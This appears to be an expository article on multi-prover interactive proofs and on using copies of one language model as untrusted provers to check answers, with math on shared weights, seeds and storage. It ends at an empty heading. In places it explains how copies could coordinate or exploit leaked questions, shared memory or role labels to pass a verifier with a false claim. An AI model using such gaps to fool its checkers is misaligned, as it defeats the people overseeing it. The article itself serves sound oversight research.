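# Copies of One AI Model as Provers in Multi-Prover Proofs

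## Multi-prover proofs and what copies of a model share

In a multi-prover interactive proof, a party with little computing power, the *verifier*, checks a claim by questioning two or more powerful parties, the *provers*, who cannot communicate with each other during the questioning. The verifier trusts none of them. It compares their answers, because provers who defend a false claim without hearing each other's questions will sometimes give inconsistent answers. The idea dates from 1988 and belongs to complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve.

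AI research has since given it a second use. Developers want to check answers from a model that they could not have worked out themselves, a problem known as scalable oversight, and the easiest way to get several strong, untrusted provers is to run one model several times. Debate, proposed in 2018, works this way. Quanta Magazine describes the idea as putting a question to two similar copies of a strong model and letting them argue it out before a judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single prover instead. One objection to using copies is that they come out of the same training with the same habits, so agreement between them is not corroboration. Whether this objection applies to a multi-prover proof depends on what the provers are allowed to have in common.

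### Completeness and soundness

The verifier starts with a claim, say that two colours are enough to colour the corners of some figure so that neighbouring corners differ. It sends the provers questions, which it picks partly at random, reads their answers, and accepts or rejects. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, honest provers can make the verifier accept it. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, no strategy of the provers makes the verifier accept with more than a stated probability. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, who introduced the model, put the two thresholds at 2/3 and 1/3:

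$$\text{claim true:}\quad \text{there exist } P_1, P_2 \text{ with } \Pr[V \text{ accepts}] \ge \tfrac{2}{3}$$

$$\text{claim false:}\quad \text{for all } P_1, P_2,\ \Pr[V \text{ accepts}] \le \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Here $V$ is the verifier, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the provers, and the probability is over all three parties' random choices. Completeness requires only one pair of provers that can convince the verifier of a true statement, while soundness must hold against every pair, including provers with unlimited computing power. Because soundness doesn't depend on a lie being too hard for the provers to compute, these proofs are attractive for checking a model stronger than the checker.

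The verifier can reduce an error of 1/3 by repeating the test. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that any claim with a two-prover proof also has one in which honest provers always pass. If such a proof has an error of 1/3, and the verifier runs it ten times and accepts only when the provers pass every time, a false claim gets through with probability at most $(1/3)^{10}$, or about one in 59,000. The runs have to come one after another, because simultaneous runs do not behave like independent ones. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser had assumed that they would in an earlier version of *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, and then found the mistake.

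### Separate rooms and the triangle game

Multi-prover proofs are usually explained with a police interrogation. Ben-Or and colleagues imagine two suspects who have worked hard on a joint alibi and are now held in separate rooms. If the alibi holds up under questioning, the interrogator can believe it, because the suspects cannot talk to each other and could not foresee the questions. In the version by Fortnow and colleagues, the two suspects are innocent of a bank robbery. They are better off in separate rooms, because each can confirm the other's account with no chance to coordinate during questioning.

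In a small example game, two provers claim that the corners of a triangle can be coloured with two colours so that neighbours always differ. The claim is false because at least two of the three corners must share a colour, and any two corners of a triangle are neighbours.

If the verifier has only one prover and asks it about two corners in turn, the prover can pass every time without basing its answers on a colouring, because it can choose its second answer after hearing both questions. If the second question is about a neighbour of the first corner, the prover gives the other colour. If it is about the same corner, the prover repeats its first answer.

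Two provers in separate rooms can't use that trick. The two-prover game is the three-corner case of the odd cycle game, which *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) defines for any ring with an odd number of corners. The corners are numbered 0, 1 and 2. The verifier picks one of six question pairs with equal probability, and each prover answers with one of two colours.

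| First prover's corner | Second prover's corner | The two answers must |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | match |
| 1 | 1 | match |
| 2 | 2 | match |
| 0 | 1 | differ |
| 1 | 2 | differ |
| 2 | 0 | differ |

The verifier needs to ask both kinds of question in the table. If it asked only about neighbouring corners, the provers could always pass by having the first answer red and the second answer blue. If it asked only about identical corners, they could always pass by both answering red. Mixing the questions works because neither prover can tell which kind it is being asked. If the first prover is asked about corner 0, it knows that the second was asked about corner 0 or corner 1 with equal probability, so it does not know whether their answers should match or differ.

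When the claim about a figure is true, honest provers can pass whatever the verifier asks. On a square, for example, they agree to colour the corners alternately red and blue, and each answers from that colouring.

How well can the provers do on the triangle, where no colouring exists? The *value* of a game is the highest probability with which they can pass the test. Write $s$ and $t$ for the questions to the first and second prover, $\pi(s,t)$ for the probability of that pair, and $V(a,b \mid s,t)$ for the verifier's rule, which equals 1 if answers $a$ and $b$ pass and 0 if they fail. A strategy agreed in advance is then a pair of functions, $a(s)$ and $b(t)$, that fix an answer to every possible question. Cleve and colleagues define the value as

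$$\omega(G) = \max_{a,\,b} \sum_{s,t} \pi(s,t)\, V\big(a(s), b(t) \mid s,t\big).$$

In the triangle game this becomes

$$\omega = \max_{a,\,b}\ \frac{1}{6}\sum_{s=0}^{2}\Big(\big[a(s)=b(s)\big] + \big[a(s)\neq b(s+1)\big]\Big),$$

where a square bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and $s+1$ wraps round from 2 to 0. Each function has eight possible forms, so the maximum runs over 64 strategies.

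The notation reflects the provers' separation, since $a$ depends only on $s$ and $b$ only on $t$. When the claim is false, the value of the game is the soundness error of one run of the test. The value also depends on what the provers share. The formula above gives what Cleve and colleagues call the classical value, which is for provers without quantum resources. Calculating the value for provers who could telephone each other would require a different formula.

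### What the provers may do

The 1988 rules place no restrictions on the provers before the questioning starts, so they can talk for as long as they like and settle on the best joint strategy. They may also know the verifier's whole procedure, including the probability of each question, and only the random draw is hidden from them. Once the questioning starts, neither prover may send the other a message or see what passes between the other and the verifier.

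Ben-Or and colleagues also give the provers a shared, read-only tape of random bits. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) gives much the same rules and states explicitly that the shared random bits must be independent of the input, which is the claim being tested.

Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, state the rule more compactly. Each prover is a function whose reply depends only on the input and on its own conversation so far. In a real exchange, a prover could learn something about the other conversation from the moment at which a question arrives, but their definition excludes this by assumption. A verifier that wants the same protection in practice can fix the order and time of every message in advance.

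The verifier therefore has to assume that the provers are isolated, because it cannot establish this by asking questions. Earlier cryptographic proofs relied on unproven assumptions about which computations are hard, and Ben-Or and colleagues acknowledged that they had traded these for an assumption of physical separation. In one of their examples, a bank customer has two cards, and the cash machine has to make sure that the cards cannot communicate once they are inside it. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) likewise acknowledges that practical use always requires some trust, since the verifier cannot check that a prover has no memory or that two provers are independent.

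### How much a second prover adds

In 1988 nobody knew whether a second prover let the verifier check anything new. The answer came within about two years, in two theorems that use the names IP and MIP for everything that a fast verifier can check with one prover and with several:

$$\mathsf{IP} = \mathsf{PSPACE}, \qquad \mathsf{MIP} = \mathsf{NEXP}.$$

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, however long it runs. NEXP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a certificate may be exponentially long, and so too long for the verifier to read, but the verifier can test whether one exists by questioning two provers. Ben-Or and colleagues had already shown that adding a third prover does not extend what the verifier can check.

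Complexity theorists believe that NEXP is strictly larger than PSPACE, but as Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More*, nobody has proved it. In his 1989 thesis, he had asked for at least an oracle that separates multi-prover proofs from single-prover proofs. Such an oracle is a fixed function that all parties can query, and with it several provers can establish claims that one prover cannot. Bouland, Huang and colleagues completed the first such separation in 2026.

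Babai and colleagues attribute the difference a second prover makes to adaptivity. A single prover can shape its later answers to fit the earlier questions, as the lone prover did with the triangle. An oracle, in the sense of a fixed table, gives each question the same answer regardless of what came before. Two provers can stand in for such a table. The verifier asks the first prover all its questions, say ten, then picks one at random and asks it to the second prover. The second prover receives only that question, so its possible answers form a fixed table. If any of the first prover's answers differs from that table, the verifier has at least a one-in-ten chance of catching it.

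With a one-in-ten chance of being caught in each run, a pair that has to cheat every time escapes detection over a hundred runs with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000. The provers may talk between runs but not during one. Talking between runs doesn't weaken the bound, because the chance of being caught in each run is one in ten whatever happened before.

These theorems concern provers with unlimited computing power, so they do not show that any actual program could play the honest prover. The 2026 protocol for resolution refutations, which certifies that a set of logical constraints has no solution, provides some evidence that the method can work at a practical scale. On formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses, it cut the verifier's running time by several orders of magnitude compared with a conventional proof checker, while the provers did about 150 times the work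 of an ordinary solver.

### What two copies have in common

A running language model includes more than its trained weights. The *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that training produced. The model uses them to turn a text into a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The *context* is that text, and it consists of the operator's instructions, the question, and whatever the model has written so far. Software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. The *seed* is the number that starts the random number generator and so fixes those draws. Many models also have *tools and storage*, such as a search engine, a folder of files or a set of notes from earlier sessions.

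A *copy* is one running instance, with the same weights as the others and a context of its own. If the verifier puts question $s$ to one copy and $t$ to another, their answers have the form

$$a = F(w, c_1, r_1, e_1, s), \qquad b = F(w, c_2, r_2, e_2, t),$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $c$ for the context before the question arrives, $r$ for the seed and $e$ for whatever the tools and storage return. The 1988 rule then has a simple form: $t$ must not affect $a$, and $s$ must not affect $b$, by any route.

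Both copies have the same weights by definition. Sharing them does not harm soundness, because training fixed the weights before the verifier chose a question. The operator may also give both copies the same opening instructions, so that $c_1 = c_2$, and the same seed, so that $r_1 = r_2$. From the first question on, however, their contexts must be kept separate.

Storage is harder to classify because it can change during the questioning. If the first copy writes "they asked me about corner 0" in a file that the second copy can open, then $e_2$ depends on $s$ and the rooms are no longer separate. A shared memory may therefore break the guarantee even if nobody meant to connect the copies.

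An operator does have one advantage over the police, which is control of the machine that runs the provers. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this control to build a proof system in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. Their verifier saves a snapshot of the model's state, asks a question, restores the snapshot and asks another, so the second answer cannot depend on the first question. Restoring the snapshot therefore serves much the same purpose as questioning a second prover in another room.

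In one experiment, their verifier called a small image classifier a median of about 76 times to check computations that called it up to $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) times. Their guarantee has conditions that matter for copies of a model. If the model makes random choices, the argument requires the snapshot to include the random tape. Soundness fails if a cheating prover can use external storage that the verifier does not rewind.

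So the 1988 definition of soundness already covers cheating provers that share a plan and a random tape. Two copies of a model share their weights and, depending on their setup, may also share a seed, a page of instructions or a disk. Which of these does soundness already cover, and which would give the provers something the 1988 rules don't allow?

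## Shared weights as a strategy agreed in advance

The 1988 rules let provers agree on a joint strategy beforehand. Weights that both copies load are one way of writing down such a strategy, so soundness already covers them. This argument depends on when the verifier draws its questions, and an operator can get that timing wrong.

### From weights to a pair of functions

Suppose an operator runs two copies with *deterministic decoding*, which means that the software always adds the most probable next token. (With random sampling, the answer also depends on the seed.) Nobody updates the weights during the questioning, and the copies have no tools or storage. Each prompt contains the claim $x$ and perhaps a label $i$, such as "you are the first prover". What copy $i$ writes next then depends only on the claim, the label and $h_i$, the transcript of its own conversation with the verifier so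 far:

$$P_i(x, h_i) = f_w(x, i, h_i).$$

Here $f_w$ is the function that the weights $w$ compute. It meets the formal definition of a prover, since Fortnow and colleagues limit only the length of a prover's messages. The functions can come from anywhere, so two provers may have worked out theirs separately or copied both from one notebook.

Soundness puts a limit, $\varepsilon$, on how often any pair of such functions can get a false claim accepted, and the pair that the weights happen to contain is one of them:

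$$\Pr\big[V \text{ accepts } f_w(x,1,\cdot),\ f_w(x,2,\cdot)\big] \;\le\; \max_{P_1,P_2} \Pr\big[V \text{ accepts } P_1, P_2\big] \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The reduction does not assume that the provers differ from each other or that their mistakes are independent, so two provers cannot break the guarantee merely by being alike. It works the same way for any number of copies the protocol calls for.

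### When the verifier draws its questions

The bound holds even for provers who tailor their functions to both the protocol and the false claim, because their functions are chosen after both. The verifier's random bits are chosen last.

For copies of a model, training counts as the meeting beforehand. A developer could train a model on the triangle game for millions of rounds, reward it whenever the verifier accepts the false claim, and then run two copies of the trained model. Training might well find the best of the 64 strategies, but the bound would still hold because it applies even to the best one. It would also hold if the model had read the verifier's source code or picked which false claim to defend.

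A model that trains on an ordinary benchmark's fixed list of questions can memorise the answers. A multi-prover proof has the same weakness if the random bits are not fresh. Suppose the verifier's program always starts its random number generator from the same number, and so always asks the first prover about corner 0 and the second about corner 1. Copies that colour corner 0 red and the other two blue then pass every time, although the same colouring would fail on corners 1 and 2. To prevent this, the operator has to draw the questions after the weights are final and keep the draw out of everything the copies read.

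### Copies that know their role

The label $i$ in the prompt matters more than it may seem to. Take any two strategies for the triangle game, $a$ for the first prover and $b$ for the second. A single function can contain both:

$$f(1, s) = a(s), \qquad f(2, t) = b(t).$$

One set of weights can encode any pair of strategies, as long as each copy can tell which prover it is. Sharing weights therefore doesn't restrict labelled copies, which can still use all 64 strategies.

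If the copies have no labels and their prompts are otherwise the same, both must use the same function $g$, so the first answers $g(s)$ and the second answers $g(t)$. There are eight such strategies, one for each way of colouring three corners with two colours. Unlabelled copies cannot do better than labelled ones, because these eight are among the 64 strategies available to labelled copies.

A label can be an explicit instruction, but a name in the header, a time stamp or a difference in wording would also work. Sometimes the protocol itself reveals the roles. In the two-prover test by Babai and colleagues, the first prover receives all the questions and the second receives only one, so a copy can work out its role by counting them. In the triangle game, the questions don't reveal the roles, because each prover is equally likely to get any of the three corners.

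### The triangle game with and without labels

No strategy passes all six question pairs. To pass the three same-corner questions, the provers must agree on the colour of every corner, so they must use a single colouring. To pass the other three, neighbouring corners must differ in that colouring, which is impossible on a triangle with two colours. At least one of the six equally likely pairs therefore fails, and the provers pass with probability at most 5/6. Cleve and colleagues reach this value by giving even-numbered corners one colour and odd-numbered corners the other. If corners 0 and 2 are red and corner 1 is blue, the provers fail only when the first gets corner 2 and the second gets corner 0.

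The number of failures is always odd. The six rules link the provers' answers in a ring, and around the ring the colour must stay the same three times and switch three times. Three switches between two colours end on the opposite colour, so the provers must break one, three or five rules. Of the 64 strategies, 12 pass five pairs, 40 pass three and 12 pass one. Half of the best 12 use the same colouring for both provers, so unlabelled copies can also reach 5/6.

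For a ring with $n$ corners, $n$ being odd, the value is

$$\omega = 1 - \frac{1}{2n},$$

which gets close to 1 as the ring grows. A single bad spot is harder to hit in a large ring. To bring the chance of accepting the false claim below 1%, the verifier needs 26 runs one after another on the triangle, and 928 on a ring with 101 corners.

If the verifier drops the same-corner questions and asks only about neighbouring corners, labelled copies pass every time, because the first can always answer red and the second blue. Unlabelled copies have only one colouring between them, and it gives the same colour to both ends of at least one side of the triangle, so they pass at most 2/3 of the time.

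More generally, suppose the verifier asks a same-corner question with probability $p$ and a neighbour question otherwise. Labelled copies have to fail somewhere, and they can choose whichever kind of question is rarer. Unlabelled copies always pass the same-corner questions, so their failure has to fall on a neighbour question:

$$\omega_{\text{labelled}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\min(p,\, 1-p), \qquad \omega_{\text{unlabelled}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}(1-p).$$

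| Share of same-corner questions | Best pass rate, labelled copies | Best pass rate, unlabelled copies |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2/3 |
| one quarter | 11/12 | 3/4 |
| one half | 5/6 | 5/6 |

An operator who was certain that the copies could not tell their roles apart would do best to drop the same-corner questions, since 2/3 is a stronger bound than 5/6. But the 2/3 bound holds only if the prompts are identical apart from the corner asked about. A stray difference, such as a session number in the header, can raise the pass rate from 2/3 to 1. When half the questions are about the same corner, the 5/6 bound holds whether or not the copies can tell their roles apart.

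The same-corner questions are *consistency checks* that hold both provers to one colouring, which the neighbour questions then test. Passing the consistency checks is no evidence for the claim. *Generalized Tsirelson Inequalities, Commuting-Operator Provers, and Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems* (Ito, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2008) describes the general technique, oracularization, as forcing provers to behave like fixed proof strings.

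### Many provers and one fixed table

Fortnow and colleagues proved that this works for every multi-prover proof. They showed that a verifier with many provers can check exactly the same claims as *probabilistic oracle machines*. These are fast programs that make random choices and can look up entries in a table, the oracle, which an untrusted party has filled in beforehand. If a claim is true, some table makes the machine accept almost certainly, and if it is false, the machine almost certainly rejects whatever table it gets.

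In one direction, a table replaces the provers. The machine runs the verifier's program, but whenever the verifier would send a message to prover $i$, the machine instead looks up the entry indexed by the claim, the number $i$, the round, and all the messages prover $i$ has received up to then. If honest provers can convince the verifier of a true claim, a table of their answers convinces the machine equally often. If some table could fool the machine about a false claim, provers who read their answers from it would fool the verifier just as often, which soundness rules out. Because the index includes $i$, one table holds every prover's strategy, as one set of weights does for labelled copies.

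The other direction takes more work, since separate provers don't have to answer from the same table. Let $n$ be the length of the input and suppose the machine looks up at most $n^k$ entries. The verifier puts $4n^{k+1}$ provers in a random order. Each time the machine needs an entry, the verifier asks the next $n$ provers for it, so no prover is asked more than once. If they all agree, the verifier uses their answer. Otherwise it rejects.

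For a true claim, the provers all answer from one good table and pass. For a false claim, consider the table that lists, for every question, the answer that most of the provers would give. If the verifier only ever hears answers from this majority table, it accepts with probability at most $2^{-n}$, because no table does better than that. The provers can gain on this only if, at some lookup, all $n$ provers in the group give an answer that differs from the majority's. At least $3n^{k+1}$ provers are still in line at that moment, and at most $2n^{k+1}$ of them can disagree with the majority. A random group of $n$ therefore consists entirely of dissenters with probability at most $(2/3)^n$. Adding this up over all the lookups gives

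$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts a false claim}] < (n^k + 1)\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^n.$$

For an input of length 50 and at most 50 lookups, the verifier needs 10,000 provers, of whom at most 2,500 answer a question, and its error is below one in 12 million. Nobody could recruit 10,000 independent experts for this, but a model would need at most 2,500 short calls. Copies also suit this proof better than a mixed group of experts would, because the honest provers all give identical answers.

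A model can also take the place of the table. With fixed weights, deterministic decoding and a fresh context for every question, its answer depends only on the current question. Mori and Itoh, in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, call such a program *static*. Kilian and Rubinfeld (1992), in *Interactive Proofs with Space Bounded Provers*, list three arrangements that earlier work had shown to be equally powerful: several separate provers, one prover whose answers follow functions fixed in advance, and one prover whose memory the verifier's side wipes after every question. Two isolated copies of a model are an example of the first, and one copy with its context cleared after every question is an example of the third.

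In the triangle game, the verifier could therefore ask one model both questions, clearing the context in between. If the prompts don't hint at which question is first, the model answers both from one colouring. The verifier can then leave out the same-corner questions, and the model passes with probability at most 2/3. With two provers who know their roles, the verifier has to use half its questions to check consistency, which lowers its chance of catching the lie in a single run from one in three to one in six.

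The tables in these proofs are too large to write out. For questions of up to 100 bits, a table has $2^{101}-1$ entries, or about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$. A set of weights can describe some of these tables far more briefly. Babai and colleagues use similarly short descriptions in a result about circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. If small circuits can compute the provers' answers, one party can give the circuits to the verifier, which can then run all the provers itself. The circuits are then what they call a publishable proof, which the verifier checks at random without talking to anyone. A weights file could serve the same purpose if the verifier had enough computing power to run it.

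### Program checking

Software engineers had a similar problem long before there were language models, since they often have to use a program without knowing whether it is correct. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, which first appeared in 1989, introduced *program checkers* for this purpose. Suppose a program $P$ is meant to compute a function $f$, and a user wants to know whether its output on the input $x$ is right. A checker $C$ is a fast randomised program that may run $P$ on $x$ and on any other inputs, and that satisfies two conditions:

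$$P = f \text{ on all inputs} \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[C \text{ outputs "correct"}] \ge \tfrac{2}{3},$$

$$P(x) \ne f(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[C \text{ outputs "incorrect"}] \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If $P$ is right on $x$ but wrong somewhere else, the checker may give either verdict. As Mori and Itoh point out, a checker provides assurance about one output, not about the whole program.

The program acts as the prover here, but a correct program for $f$ can only compute $f$, whereas an honest prover in a general proof may send any message that helps. Blum and Kannan showed that a yes-or-no problem has a checker exactly when both its "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that obey this restriction, with a prover that is a fixed function. By the oracle theorem, such a proof is equivalent to a multi-prover proof in which honest provers answer only questions about the problem itself. A checker can therefore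 run a multi-prover proof with one program acting as every prover.

Babai and colleagues do this explicitly. In one of their constructions, a tester picks $n^3$ random inputs and runs a multi-prover proof for every bit of the program's output on each input, with the program under test acting as all of the provers. They also proved that the hardest problems solvable in exponential time have checkers, so a fast checker can catch mistakes in a program whose work it could never redo. They left open whether NP-complete problems, the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly, also have checkers.

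These results assume a static program, but real programs are not always static. Kilian and Rubinfeld mention hardware faults that develop over time and programs in which one run has side effects on later runs. In *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings*, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1989) studied how to check *adaptive* programs, whose answers may depend on earlier calls. A chatbot that keeps the conversation in its context is adaptive in this sense.

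A second copy helps here in the same way as the second prover in the test by Babai and colleagues. It receives only one of the checker's questions, so it has no earlier questions to adapt its answer to. If the first copy answers that question differently, the checker may catch the inconsistency.

Kilian and Rubinfeld found a way to use just one copy, provided that it can carry at most $s$ bits from one question to the next. A prover with $s$ bits of memory is always in one of $2^s$ states, and in each state it answers like a fixed table. Their verifier first runs a test designed for memoryless provers, repeated until the error is at most $2^{-s}/6$. With probability at least 5/6, none of the $2^s$ tables would pass this test. If none would pass but the prover does, then the table for its current state contradicts at least one of the $m$ answers it has given. The verifier then asks $3m$ more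 questions, each picked at random from those it has already asked. Each repeat has at least a one-in-$m$ chance of exposing a contradiction, so the prover passes all of them with probability at most $e^{-3}$, about 5%.

The overhead grows in proportion to $s$, so the method suits a device with a small memory. Kilian and Rubinfeld apply it to bank cards, where a single card with limited memory could replace the two cards that Ben-Or and colleagues had proposed. For a model with a long context, using a second copy or clearing the context is more practical.

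### Copies that reason alike

A natural objection is that two copies of a model may seem to be communicating after all, since they can agree on a plan without meeting. Human accomplices have to meet to do this, and the police can hope they forgot to discuss something. But each copy can reason that the other has the same weights and will reach the same conclusions, so they can settle on a plan even for a question neither expected.

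Copies of one model do have an advantage over accomplices who forget their plan, but the soundness bound already allows for provers who follow a complete plan. Because the copies reason alike, they can reach such a plan without meeting, which gives them no advantage over provers who did meet. However long a copy reasons, it starts from its own question and ends with an answer, so its reasoning is a way of computing $a(s)$ or $b(t)$.

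The triangle game shows why simulating the other copy isn't enough. Suppose both copies use the strategy of answering red for corners 0 and 2 and blue for corner 1, and the first copy gets a question about corner 2. Under the rules, the second copy got either corner 2 or corner 0. The first copy can simulate the second perfectly, but the simulated answer is red in both cases. The first copy should answer red if the second got corner 2 and blue if it got corner 0. It can't determine which by simulation, because the second copy's actual question is an input that the first copy doesn't have.

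The first copy might decide to switch to blue for corner 2. If the second copy reasons the same way and also switches, the copies now pass when the questions are about corners 2 and 0, but fail when they are about corners 1 and 2. If only the first copy switches, they fail when both are asked about corner 2. Each revision only moves the failure to another pair of questions. How often real copies settle on the same plan has to be measured by experiment, but even copies that always did so would pass no more than 5/6 of the time.

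### Whether the model can play the honest part

Soundness holds for any model, even one that answers at random, but completeness requires provers that can defend a true claim, and a given model may not be able to.

In theory, the honest provers may need enormous computing power. Babai and colleagues showed that exponential-time provers are enough for problems solvable in exponential time. For the larger class NEXP, Fortnow and colleagues point out that the provers may need more computing power than the class itself provides, because they have to find a certificate, not just know that one exists. They also have to find the same certificate, for example by agreeing to take the first in alphabetical order.

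Shared weights help with this last requirement. A square has two correct colourings, one with corner 0 red and one with corner 0 blue. If the first prover uses one and the second uses the other, their answers differ on every same-corner question and match on every neighbour question. They fail all eight question pairs, although the claim is true and each prover has a correct colouring. Unlabelled copies with deterministic decoding can't fail this way, since they compute the same function, but labelled copies can if their labels happen to lead them to different colourings. Reasoning alike is useful here, and training the copies on the protocol may be the easiest way to make sure that they choose the same colouring.

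Randomness can also lead a verifier to reject an honest prover. Kilian and Rubinfeld note that this may happen when their verifier repeats a question and a prover that makes random choices answers it differently the second time. A deterministic prover avoids this, but replacing a random prover with the best deterministic one may take far more computation.

A model that makes the same mistake every time is no better off. Suppose two unlabelled copies defend the true claim about the square, but their shared colouring has one corner wrong. They pass all four same-corner questions but fail on the two sides that meet at that corner, so their pass rate is 6/8, lower than the 5/6 that the best liars achieve on the triangle. A rejection therefore shows only that these copies could not defend the claim, which may still be true.

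## Shared sampling seeds as shared randomness

Most chatbots sample their answers, so a copy may answer the same question differently the second time, and its answers are no longer a function of the question alone. An operator who gives two copies the same seed also gives them the same random draws. The 1988 rules allow this, since the provers may share a random tape. A short averaging argument shows why the shared draws cannot help the provers pass, but it depends on conditions that an operator can break without noticing.

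### A sampled answer as a function of question and seed

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe the sampling method that most modern serving programs use. Before each token, the model computes a score $\ell_i$, called a logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The software then generates a noise value $g_i$ for every token from the seed and picks

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i),$$

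where $T$, the temperature, controls how much the noise matters. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, because with that choice each token wins exactly as often as its probability at that temperature requires. At $T=0$ the noise drops out and the most probable token always wins.

Once the seed is fixed, nothing random remains in this procedure. The answers of two copies to questions $s$ and $t$ are therefore

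$$a = F_1(s, r), \qquad b = F_2(t, r),$$

where $r$ is the seed and the subscript stands for the copy's label. If the copies have separate seeds $r_1$ and $r_2$, let $r$ be the pair $(r_1, r_2)$ and let each copy use only its own half. The same notation then covers shared seeds, separate seeds and any mixture.

### The averaging argument

Let $\rho(r)$ be the probability of seed $r$, and let $\pi$, $V$ and $\omega$ be the question probabilities, the verifier's rule and the value of the game, as before. Then

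$$
\begin{aligned}
\Pr[\text{pass}] &= \sum_{r}\sum_{s,t} \Pr(r,s,t)\; V\big(F_1(s,r),\,F_2(t,r) \mid s,t\big)\\
&= \sum_{r}\rho(r)\sum_{s,t} \pi(s,t)\; V\big(F_1(s,r),\,F_2(t,r) \mid s,t\big)\\
&= \sum_{r}\rho(r)\,v(r)\\
&\le \max_{r}\, v(r)\\
&\le \omega(G).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line adds up the probabilities of all combinations of seed and questions on which the copies pass. The second line splits each joint probability into a factor for the seed and a factor for the questions, which is correct only if the two are independent. For a fixed seed, $F_1$ and $F_2$ are functions of the question alone, so the inner sum is the pass rate of one deterministic strategy, written $v(r)$ in the third line. The fourth line holds because a mean can't exceed the largest value averaged. The last line holds because $\omega$ is the maximum pass rate over all deterministic strategies, including the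 one given by the seed with the highest pass rate.

Any probabilistic strategy is a weighted mixture of deterministic ones, as Cleve and colleagues note when they define the classical value. This also holds for longer conversations, because with the seed fixed, each reply is a function of the copy's own transcript. Dwork, Feige and colleagues (1993), in *Low communication 2-prover zero-knowledge proofs for NP*, call this a standard lemma and begin their soundness proof with it so that they only have to consider deterministic provers.

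In the triangle game, every seed selects one of the 64 strategies, each of which passes 5/6, 1/2 or 1/6 of the time. If four equally likely seeds select strategies with pass rates of 5/6, 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, the copies pass 7/12 of the time. If every seed selects one of the best strategies, the copies pass 5/6 of the time, the highest rate any choice of seeds can achieve.

The highest possible pass rate is the same with separate seeds, since copies can ignore their seeds and follow a fixed plan. But copies that use their seeds can pass much less often with separate seeds than with a shared one. Suppose each copy picks at random one of the six colourings that use both colours, and answers from it. With a shared seed that makes both pick the same colouring, they pass 5/6 of the time. With separate seeds they pass half the time, because their answers are independent. In both cases each copy answers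 red half the time at every corner, so the verifier could not tell the cases apart by studying one copy.

Honest copies can gain more from a shared seed. If a model is equally likely to pick either of the square's two correct colourings, copies with separate seeds pick different ones and fail half the time, even though the claim is true. A shared seed that makes them pick the same colouring raises their pass rate from 1/2 to 1.

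### One seed on two different prompts

The copies in a proof get different questions, so a shared seed feeds the same noise into different probabilities. How often the results still agree is a problem that Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, solved exactly. Two parties have different probability distributions, $p$ and $q$, over the same list of items. Each must draw an item from its own distribution, and they want their items to match without exchanging any messages. If both use the same Gumbel noise, they match with probability

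$$\Pr[a=b] \;=\; \sum_{j}\frac{1}{\sum_i \max\!\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j},\,\frac{q_i}{q_j}\right)} \;\ge\; \frac{1-D}{1+D},$$

where $j$ runs over the items that both could draw, and $D$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any set of items. Suppose one copy answers red with probability 60% and the other with probability 50%. With separate seeds they give the same colour half the time. With a shared seed they do so 90% of the time, which is the most that any method could achieve, even with messages.

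With longer lists, messages can raise the match rate. Daliri and colleagues show that, for $n$ items, a number of bits proportional to $\log(n/\epsilon)$ is enough to bring it within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, $1-D$. Without messages, the two draws are independent given the shared noise, which is the property the averaging argument uses.

A shared seed can make the copies agree more often without raising their pass rate. Suppose they answer each triangle question with a single word, red or blue, each with probability 1/2 at every corner. With a shared seed, both copies choose the same word, whichever corners they are asked about. They pass every same-corner question and fail every neighbour question, so their pass rate is 1/2, no higher than with separate seeds. The shared seed helps only if the copies first write out a colouring and then read the answer off it. The same sampling noise then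 acts on nearly the same text in both copies, so they will usually write the same colouring.

*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) ran a multiple-choice test many times, using one seed for all the questions in each run. The shares of answers A, B, C and D varied from run to run because the noise in each run made particular letters more likely. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, these shares had 11.8 times the variance they had after each question's answers were shuffled between runs. With independent draws, the ratio was 1.03.

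*Break Step* (2026) sampled free text from five small models and found that 6% to 9% of samples opened with the same three words as another sample when all requests shared one seed. When each request had its own seed, at most 0.3% did. The sampling noise depends on the seed, the position in the text and the token's number in the vocabulary, but not on the model. Two models that share a seed and a vocabulary numbering therefore tend to write the same words at the same positions.

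Other researchers share seeds on purpose. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, imagine an evaluator who compares two models without knowing that they are identical copies. With separate seeds, one copy may look better by luck, but with a shared seed they give the same answers, so the comparison can end immediately. For models that differed, sharing the random noise cut the number of samples needed on three standard benchmarks by up to 75%. Sharing noise correlates the two models' outputs without changing either model's output distribution. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) is closer to the provers' situation because it reuses noise across different prompts with similar meanings, so that one model's answers contradict each other less often.

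### How far a seed reproduces an output

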